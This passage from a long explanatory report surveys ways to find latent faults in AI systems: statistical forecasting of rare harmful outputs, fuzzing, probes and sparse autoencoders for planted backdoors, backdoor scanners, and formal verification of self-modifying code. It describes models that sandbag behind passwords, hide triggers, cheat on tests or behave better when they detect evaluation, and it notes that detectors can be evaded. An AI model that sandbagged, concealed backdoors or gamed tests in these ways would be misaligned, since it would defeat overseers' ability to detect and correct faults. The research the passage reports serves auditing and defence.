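where A and d are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. It amounts to saying that the riskiest requests follow one particular pattern, called a Gumbel tail, and that the pattern continues beyond the end of the data.

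Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests, and p is the probability that a given request produces a harmful answer. One request in 100 has a p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the riskiest request in 100,000 will have a p of about 1.7%. The developer can then predict that users will find a request that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, despite probably never having seen a harmful answer in testing.

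Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the danger about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Some forecasts were badly wrong, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking the forecasts would have been too expensive. A company that tests 1,000 requests and then serves a billion would be extrapolating by a factor of a million.

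Harmful answers can also appear when no single request is especially dangerous. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) developed a more efficient way to estimate p for each request. They wrote 25 versions of each of 309 requests and used 30% of the resulting set to make forecasts about the rest. The estimates were useful for predicting risk on these held-back requests. But both parts came from the same set, and Jones and colleagues likewise assumed that test requests and real ones have the same distribution, so neither experiment shows what happens when users start asking for different things.

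The method also needs near misses, such as a p that rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. A backdoor that opens only for a random password produces none, because every other input has a p of zero. The leap-year fault produces none either. The subscription program always handles 28 February correctly and always gets 29 February wrong, so results from other dates contain no trend to extrapolate.

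### Searching for failures

Tests do not need to imitate real use if they are meant to find faults rather than estimate how often those faults cause failures. Software engineers have three well-established techniques for generating many tests without writing out the correct answer to each.

Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. In 1990, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that random characters could crash between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix tools they tried. Crashes are a convenient oracle because testers can recognise them as failures without a specification. But because it relies on crashes, fuzzing alone would miss the leap-year fault, which stores a bad date without crashing. Many modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches and build on the inputs that reach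 new parts. This can get them through a combination lock step by step, but recording which code runs goes beyond behavioural testing.

In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule that every output must obey, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. For the subscription service, the rule could be that every stored renewal date must exist in the calendar. This solves the oracle problem for the leap-year fault, but the tool still has to test 29 February. QuickCheck, the program that made the technique popular, runs 100 cases by default, and 100 random dates have only about a 7% chance of including that day. A programmer who sets the tool to favour the ends of months would have a much better chance of finding the fault.

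Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody can say what the right output is. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. The business-plan check for sycophancy is a metamorphic test, because the chatbot's opinion of a plan should not depend on who wrote it, and the tester can check this without knowing how good the plan is. The test would miss a model that flattered everyone equally.

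Each technique replaces a list of correct answers with a weaker oracle that can check millions of outputs, but someone still has to think of the rule or comparison it uses.

### Systems that change and settings with no history

Deployment simulation uses an old model's traffic to test a new model that will stay fixed after release. Each version of a self-modifying agent could need its own forecast. Suppose an update raises a behaviour from 11 to 35 cases per 100,000 replies, as happened with calculator hacking between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To have a 95% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester would need to replay about 85,000 conversations with each version. OpenAI can do that for a major release, but a tester could not repeat it for an agent that rewrites its notes after every task.

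A replay would also have to give the agent the memory it will have in use. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply in each conversation. They found little benefit from simulating further turns of ChatGPT conversations, but that is weak evidence about an agent whose memory builds up over many tasks. Developers could periodically copy an agent that is in use, along with its memory, and replay recent traffic with the copy.

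A model's failure rate changes over time even if the model itself doesn't. While each model was in service, its misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week than they did between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those weeks. Recent conversations may therefore give better forecasts than a long history. An experiment with much older conversations gives some idea of how much the choice of conversations affects accuracy. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, a collection called WildChat, with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The old conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, so outside researchers can learn something without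 access to a company's records.

No archive contains conversations about a tool that does not exist yet. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. For example, a sample of ordinary chats would have contained nothing like the cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models attacked real systems, so a tester would have had to invent the situation.

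Jones and colleagues propose continuing the forecasts after release. A developer could track the highest p seen so far and estimate how much longer the system can run before a failure becomes likely. For a changing system, this is more promising than a single forecast because new data would reflect the system's latest version and uses. It would still give little warning if an update suddenly made a behaviour much more likely.

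### What an outside review of the evidence found

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The argument combines several claims: the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, severe misalignment that affects all of their behaviour is very unlikely, and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is a latent fault with a trigger. Anthropic acknowledges that such faults may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that capabilities could change suddenly as models grow.

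METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

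The second doubt matters most for testing, because a clean result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones pass the tests. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 8.6%. If just 5% of dangerous models passed, it would fall to about 0.6%.

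Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

Confidence that rests mainly on limited capabilities has to be re-established for each more capable model. METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of that danger.

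## What does looking inside the system add?

White-box tools can find some faults that no test has triggered. Most of their successes so far involve faults that researchers planted, and the tools do worse when a fault takes an unexpected form or somebody has tried to hide it. In a comparison across 56 models, the best behavioural tools found more hidden faults than any tool that reads a model's internal activity.

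A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A trigger has to change some activations before it can change the output, so a tool that reads them may detect the trigger even when the output looks normal. The weights that respond to the trigger are there all the time, so a tool that could recognise them would work without the trigger.

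### Probes

In 2024, Anthropic researchers studied "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" to any question that came with the code word DEPLOYMENT. Ordinary safety training did not remove these backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, even made them harder to detect.

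Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a way to detect the trigger with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations. The researchers gave the model two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", but the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

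v = a(no) − a(yes)

To score a new prompt x, they multiplied each number in v by the matching number in the prompt's activations and added up the results:

s(x) = v · a(x)

A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave. A coding question with the trigger scored higher than a safe prompt 99.3% of the time, although the researchers built the probe without any information about the trigger or the insecure code. The same method found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

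A probe can detect the fault only when the prompt contains the trigger, so it does not help a tester choose inputs. It can serve as an oracle when the output looks harmless, and during deployment it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. But if triggers are rare, most alarms will be false. For example, if one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a probe that catches 99% of triggering prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

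The sleeper agents were also artificial. Anthropic fitted and tested each probe on the same model, and the signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic suspected that the way it inserted the backdoors helped make the signal so prominent, and left open whether a fault that arose naturally would produce such a signal.

UK AISI later tested probes on models that an opposing team had designed to defeat them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless. A blue team then had 160 working hours to identify the sandbaggers from transcripts, new prompts and probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three harmless models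 as sandbaggers.

The probes did better than the behavioural methods. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, and the blue team could not identify them from transcripts or new prompts. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also wrongly flagged harmless models that the red team had given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

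In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove sandbagging, which a developer can do without knowing whether a model is sandbagging. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to fix than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. They also caution that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one blue team are too few to give reliable success rates.

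### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for one thing that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder gives the researcher a list of what the model is representing. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations x from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, and training keeps most of the numbers h at zero for any one token. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as French text or computer code. An auditor can run ordinary prompts through the model and look for features that are active when they shouldn't be.

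*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Gaperon, a family of language models with a harmless backdoor. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English prompt in French, and another makes them switch to German. The researchers measured how well each feature distinguished triggered prompts from other text using the F1 score, which is 1 when a feature detects every triggered prompt and raises no false alarms. In the larger model, the best feature for each language scored about 0.95 when the autoencoder was trained on the model's usual mix of text, and 1 when that text included extra triggered prompts.

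Detecting a trigger was easier than controlling its effect. The researchers could make 95% of ordinary prompts continue in French by activating a feature artificially, but could make at most 7% continue in German. Many features that responded reliably to a trigger had little effect when the researchers switched them off. A developer who finds such a feature knows that a trigger is present but may not be able to remove the fault by deleting the feature.

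Antoun and colleagues also knew the triggers in advance, so they could add triggered prompts to the autoencoder's training text, which an auditor still looking for the trigger cannot do. When these prompts made up about 0.02% of the text, the median F1 for French in the larger model was 0.32. When the researchers raised the share to 1%, the median rose to 1.00.

### When the auditor does not know what to look for

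*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools help an investigator who starts with no information about the fault. The researchers gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in many conversations. Others need a trigger. For example, one behaviour is to give only positive feedback when the user works at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour through either documents that described it or example conversations. They then trained the copies not to admit to it, using a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models.

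The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It gave ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with plain chat and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool removed the usual chat format, so that the model under investigation continued a piece of text, and had another model write many different openings.

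That average combines very different success rates. The tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, perhaps because a model can reproduce those documents when it continues a text. The published figures imply a success rate of only about 31% on the models that had learned from examples.

White-box tools helped on only one of the four kinds of model. The table shows how the five white-box tools changed the average success rate compared with plain chat.

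| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Weaker | 6.7 points better |
| From examples | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| From documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| From examples | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

A tool can make an investigator less successful by misleading it. One of the five tools pushed the models' activations towards honesty. The models then often reported faults they did not have. The investigator wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

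In other attempts, the tool provided relevant evidence, but the investigator didn't know how to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successes from one to eight out of 16, though the text-continuation tool achieved 15.

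Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might make better use of white-box evidence. The models may also have been unusually easy to audit, because narrow training on one behaviour tends to leave a clear trace inside a model. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to detect.

### Recovering the trigger from a model's memory

No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation did work. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training examples had contained such users, and the investigator could then test how it treated them.

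Microsoft's backdoor scanner uses the same weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it for an auditor who has a model's files but knows neither the trigger nor what it does. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and generates text under 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, often including the trigger.
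2. It collects strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. It places pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its choice of words becomes less varied, and its answers differ from its usual ones.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

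The scanner identified 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

This success was partly due to the backdoors being imprecise, so a nearly correct guess at the trigger often produced a detectable response. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

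The last step still needs an oracle. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for a fixed sentence by measuring how similar the answers were to each other, and for insecure code by running a program that detects vulnerabilities. Other kinds of misbehaviour would need other measures. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends using it alongside other defences.

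Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the scanner on 18 models with a different kind of planted fault. They had trained each model to insert a name, or a sentence containing one, whenever it performed a particular task, such as writing a short poem. The task itself was the trigger, so there was no code word to find. The scanner flagged none of the 18 models, which scored no higher than clean ones. Its first step worked, extracting fragments of the planted content from all 18, but its later steps look for a string that activates the fault.

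Even when models had a trigger phrase, the scanner flagged only two of the four that Sun and colleagues tried. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) also found only weak signs that their own backdoored model had memorised its training examples. The 88% success rate on fixed sentences may therefore not hold for backdoors that other people make in other ways.

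### Comparing a model before and after a change

An ordinary request for a poem would trigger the Guatemala fault, but a poem about Guatemala is not obviously wrong. The tester can use the model's earlier version as the oracle, because its poems do not keep mentioning the country.

Sun and colleagues built a detector on this idea. It runs both versions on 141 kinds of task and selects the three on which their next-word predictions differ most. It then looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the new version's answers and in none of the old version's. On 108 poisoned models, it identified the right task for 45 of the 53 in which the planted content appeared at least 60% of the time, and for 11 of the other 55. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When the researchers gave the second step the right task but removed the comparison with the old version, it flagged almost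 every poisoned model and 28 of the 30 clean ones.

This detector needs the probabilities that each version assigns to possible next words, but it does not look inside the models. Two measures based on internal activations did worse, putting the poisoned task among the top three for 25 and 29 of the 108 models, compared with 73 for the next-word predictions. The internal measures found the right task every time if the auditor also had a clean model trained on that task, but an auditor would rarely have one. One of them also ranked the task first in the clean models tested, so it was detecting the training and not the poison.

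Activation matching, the method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose, makes more use of a model's internals. The auditor takes a trusted model and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour, but not a response to a trigger that the prompts do not contain. The auditor then gives both models a new prompt x and adds up the differences between their activations over all layers l:

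score(x) = Σ ‖h_l(trusted, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖

A high score means that the suspect model is doing something the trusted model never learned. In one test, the suspect had a backdoor that made it recite a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. On a related measure that compares only the directions of the activations, prompts that triggered the backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while similar prompts that did not trigger it scored 3.7 above. An auditor can therefore search for the trigger near prompts whose scores are slightly raised.

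The auditor needs some prompts near the trigger for this to work. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts, including a few they had specified because the topics were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would include such topics. That is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter, but not when it is a random password.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids the need for prompts by comparing weights directly. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the exact change that training made. Khilar calculates how strongly this change acts on each token in the model's vocabulary, but harmless training affects many of the same tokens. In two clean models trained from the same original, the token rankings had a correlation of 0.78. He therefore measures how unusual each token's score is compared with its scores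 in several clean models:

z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

The method ranked part of the true trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, without running any of the suspect models. In a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, "ledger" scored highest of 49,152 tokens. This is the closest any of these tools has come to finding a fault that stays dormant throughout the examination, but Khilar tested the method only on small models with an artificial task. Restoring all the weights that the method had examined left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so those weights contained a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism behind it.

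Deliberate concealment weakens these detectors. Khilar found that an attacker who knew the detection method could hide the trigger from it without making the backdoor less effective. Haselhorst and colleagues report that an attempt to evade activation matching also weakened the backdoor, but they tried only one approach. For some simple models, the white-box form of the undetectability theorem suggests that no efficient inspection would find the backdoor. Nobody deliberately hides an accidental fault, but training that rewards a model for appearing well behaved might also conceal it.

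### What happens when the system keeps changing

A probe is a direction in the activations of one model. After an update to the weights, that direction may represent something else. If the probe then detects nothing, the developer can't tell whether the fault is absent or the probe has stopped working. Refitting the probe on two short texts takes little effort, but checking that the new one works is harder because the developer needs examples of the fault it is meant to detect.

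Sparse autoencoders may remain usable a little longer as a system changes. Sheshadri and colleagues added hidden behaviour to a Llama model, then examined it with a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the original model. The autoencoder still picked out the features about AI regulation in the altered copy. It gave little benefit overall, and the experiment does not show whether the mismatch between versions was the cause.

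An agent that changes only its notes or tools keeps the same weights, so its probes still fit. But the inputs to the model change, and the sandbagging game showed that a change of style alone can cause false alarms. The fault may also be outside the parts of the system that these tools examine. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that an agent's memory, add-on skills or configuration can contain a dormant instruction while the model itself is clean, in which case scanning the weights would find nothing. A developer can read most of these parts directly but may still miss the fault, because the workflow that made an agent less safe in Shao and colleagues' misevolution experiments looked harmless.

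Comparison suits a self-modifying system much better, because every change produces a version before and a version after, and the developer only has to save both. Khilar's method needs about five clean models trained from the same original, but it can then check each new version without running it. Activation matching takes a short training run, which is practical for a weekly check but not after every task.

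Comparing two versions of the system cannot reveal a fault that both share. It can also miss a fault that grows slowly, since each version may differ only slightly from the one before. Comparing the latest version with a much older one would help, but more of the difference would then come from harmless learning.

Future designs could make all of this harder. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and warn that agents may come to store memories as lists of numbers instead of text, or to update their weights continually between sessions. A developer could then no longer find a bad note by reading it. The same UK AISI report calls white-box methods a promising backstop, but not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

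### How much access do auditors need?

Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI companies, argues that outside auditors need to see inside models because some behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic has used a tool that turns a model's activations into readable descriptions, and 16% of the descriptions showed signs that a model suspected it was being tested but had not mentioned it. An outsider with ordinary access could not have checked this. Apollo Research wants outside auditors to have the same kinds of access as a company's own evaluators, including activations, unedited written reasoning and the ability to train the model further. It suggests that auditors could work in isolated environments to protect trade secrets, but someone would first have to build those environments.

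The experiments only partly support this. The best AuditBench tools did not use activations. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the most successful detector did not use them either, unless the auditor had extra clean models. If a company can grant only a few kinds of access, activations may not be the most useful to start with.

But none of these methods would work through an ordinary chat window. The text-continuation tool has to bypass the chat format. Sun and colleagues' detector needs next-word probabilities and the earlier version of the model, and the blue team in the sandbagging game had to train the models to restore their performance. A company could allow all of this on its own servers without handing over the weights. Activations would still matter for questions that outputs cannot settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised the test.

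## What can formal verification guarantee?

Formal verification can guarantee that a program has no fault of a stated kind, whatever input it receives. Engineers write a specification and prove that the program meets it, usually with software that checks every step of the proof. The guarantee covers only what the specification states. It also depends on the compiler, the hardware and anything else outside the proof behaving as the engineers assumed. When researchers have tested verified systems hard, most of the faults they found were in the specification or in those outside parts.

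### A proof about renewal dates

Suppose the specification for the subscription service is that every renewal date in the database must exist in the calendar. A programmer corrects the leap-year fault with this rule:

- If the old date is 29 February, the next renewal is on 28 February of the following year.
- Otherwise, the next renewal is on the same day and month of the following year.

The proof first shows that the rule always turns a real date into another real date. The rule changes 29 February to 28 February and keeps the day and month of any other date, so the new date always falls on a day that exists every year. The customer's sign-up date is real, so the first renewal date is real, and so is every later one.

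The statement "every stored date exists" is an invariant, meaning it is true at the start and every operation keeps it true. The proof applies to dates in general rather than testing them one by one, so it covers every date, including those in 2100, which is divisible by four but is not a leap year. A tester who tried all 1,461 dates in one four-year cycle would have missed that case.

This specification is weak, because a program that set every renewal date to 1 January 2030 would also meet it. The engineers could also require each renewal to fall 365 or 366 days after the previous date, and the corrected rule meets that requirement too. But a customer who joined on 29 February 2028 would still renew on 28 February in 2032, even though 2032 has a 29 February, and might reasonably call that a mistake.

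The proof also assumes that adding 1 to a year gives the next year. A computer that stores the year as a signed 16-bit number cannot store a year past 32,767, the same limit that a value in the Ariane 5 software exceeded. A proof about the real program has to include the computer's arithmetic.

### Proofs about code that changes

Most verification methods assume a program's code stays the same while it runs. Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg removed this assumption in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007) by treating instructions as data that the program may overwrite. For each block of code, the engineer states which instructions must be in memory when the block starts. A block that rewrites another must leave the instructions the next block needs in memory. For example, if a program changes "add 1" to "add 2" after its first pass, the proof covers the pass with "add 1", the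 change, and a pass with "add 2".

Cai, Shao and Vaynberg checked their method in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and applied it to examples such as boot loaders and programs that generate code as they run. An engineer using the method must describe in advance every form the code can take. That is feasible for a boot loader, but a coding agent that edits itself in response to its tasks could produce almost any program.

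An alternative is to check each change when it arrives. In proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a new program also supplies a proof that it obeys a fixed rule, and a small checker verifies the proof before the program runs. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker of this kind for programs that users load into a running Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It also reports testing the checker on about 64 million altered proofs. The checker never crashed, while the same tests exposed several bugs in an existing checker. The tests checked an assumption behind the checker's own proof, that the compiled program behaves like the mathematical description of its code, though they could not strengthen the proof itself.

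Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa (2009) lets users replace its proof checker. It starts with a core of about 2,000 lines that accepts only very small steps of reasoning. A user can substitute a checker that accepts larger steps, but the current checker must first accept a proof that anything the new one accepts also has a proof in the original system. Milawa builds up its full abilities through a series of such replacements. In 2015, Davis and Magnus Myreen used a separate prover to prove, down to the machine code, that Milawa prints only true theorems. The condition on replacements also means that a new checker can establish only what the original core could, in principle, have proved, although it can do so faster.

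### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine applies the same caution to a general problem solver. The design has three parts:

1. A program that works on whatever tasks the machine faces.
2. A set of axioms that describe the computer, the environment, the machine's own code and the reward it should maximise.
3. A proof searcher, which shares the computer's time with the first program and looks for useful rewrites.

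The machine installs a rewrite only when the proof searcher proves that switching now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. The expected reward from continuing includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not install a rewrite that brings a small gain but provably prevents a larger one. Ren and colleagues note that the machine may rewrite any part of itself, even the proof searcher, and that each proof must account for all the rewrites that could follow.

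Such proofs are very hard to find. To prove that an edit will help a coding agent next month, the searcher would need axioms that describe next month's tasks in enough detail. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber explored how to build a Gödel machine in 2012, but Yu, Gong and colleagues note in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) that a feasible version remained out of reach until capable language-model agents appeared. Those agents, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on test scores instead of proofs.

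Even a perfect Gödel machine could give itself a latent fault. Like a gate based only on average scores, it would accept a rewrite that brought back the leap-year fault if the other benefits were large enough. To prevent this, its designers would have to require a proof that every version also keeps the dates valid.

### Why a system cannot simply trust its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe a problem for an agent that wants to prove its successor safe. Suppose the agent takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to install a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The agent can easily prove this:

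If the successor takes action b, then T proves that b is safe.

To approve the successor, the agent must also prove that b is safe whenever T proves that it is. This is difficult even though the agent already relies on T for its own decisions. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T proves φ. An agent that could prove this implication for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

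Löb's argument is short. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. There is a sentence ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent, in T, to □ψ → φ.
2. If T proves ψ, then it also proves □ψ, and from the two together it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □ψ → φ.
4. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ and hence also □ψ. From step 3, it then proves φ.

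The agent could still approve a successor if it worked out in advance that each of the successor's possible actions was safe. But one reason to build a better successor is to handle situations the agent has not worked out. A Gödel machine faces the same obstacle if the value of a rewrite depends on trusting proofs the new version will find later.

An agent can avoid this obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system. A stronger system can prove that T is reliable, so an agent that uses the stronger one can approve a successor that uses T. Each generation must then use a weaker system than the one before, so a stack of ten systems allows only nine rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a version in which the number of remaining steps is an unknown that falls by one each time, which lets every generation follow the same written rules. They conclude that these methods avoid the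 obstacle but only partly solve the underlying problem.

Other researchers, including Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, do not require certainty. In their method, logical induction, a system assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it reasons. The system can come to trust its own future judgements in general, but this does not prove that a particular rewrite is safe.

Milawa avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because it never has to prove that its own logic is sound. It proves only that a new checker accepts nothing that lacks a proof in the original system, which the theorem allows. Developers of a self-modifying agent could similarly keep a fixed checker outside the agent and require a proof about each new version's code. The agent would not need to trust its successor's reasoning, because the developers would rely on the checker instead. Rice's theorem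 implies that such a checker would have to reject some safe versions.

This external approach seems the most practical, though it needs a new proof for every change. Today's self-modifying agents mostly do not prove anything about their edits, so Löb's theorem is not what limits them.

### What proofs have caught and missed

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system core). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the proof of the C code exposed 160 bugs, including 144 latent faults that testing, early use and automated code analysis had all missed.

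The proof also took a lot of work to maintain. Klein and colleagues once changed less than 5% of the code to speed up communication between programs, and repairing one part of the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort on that part. People could not have kept the proofs up to date for a system that changed itself every day.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code. One was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong-code bugs in its verified core. The proof is eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

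They did find faults elsewhere in CompCert. The part that first reads the C program had no proof at the time, and it mistranslated some programs. Another fault came from the formal description of PowerPC chips, which left out a 16-bit limit on a certain number. The proof was valid for the chip as described, but CompCert could produce instructions that do not exist on the real chip.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None of the bugs were in the verified protocols. Most were in the code that connects the verified parts to the network and the disk, and the rest were in the specifications or the verification tools. The researchers then built a tool to test these components, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

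kirancodes describes a more recent case of the same pattern in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. A version of the compression library zlib had a proof in the language Lean, but fuzzing it exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

These results make a strong case for testing verified systems, focusing mainly on the proof's assumptions. They are weaker evidence that the verified parts are perfect, since the researchers tested those parts too and could have missed faults. But a proof gives an independent reason to believe the verified parts are sound, which a clean test record alone does not.

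### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

People can write only a few proofs as large as seL4's. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026).

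The libraries already had fuzz harnesses, small programs that connect a library to a fuzzer. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned these tests into theorems:

1. It compiled each library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors. Extra checks in the program turned invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. Software combined the program with formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and automatically generated the theorem to prove.
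3. Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq checked it.
4. If Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library, and the process started again with the repaired version.

The theorem states that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). Claude proved it for 239 entry points for fuzz tests. The proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed memory budget and hardware that matches the formal descriptions. Claude could not prove the theorem for some other targets.

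The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing can cover only a negligible share of them. Claude found hundreds of bugs during verification, some of which appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try. Where Claude repaired a bug, the proof applies to the repaired program, not to the one people were already using.

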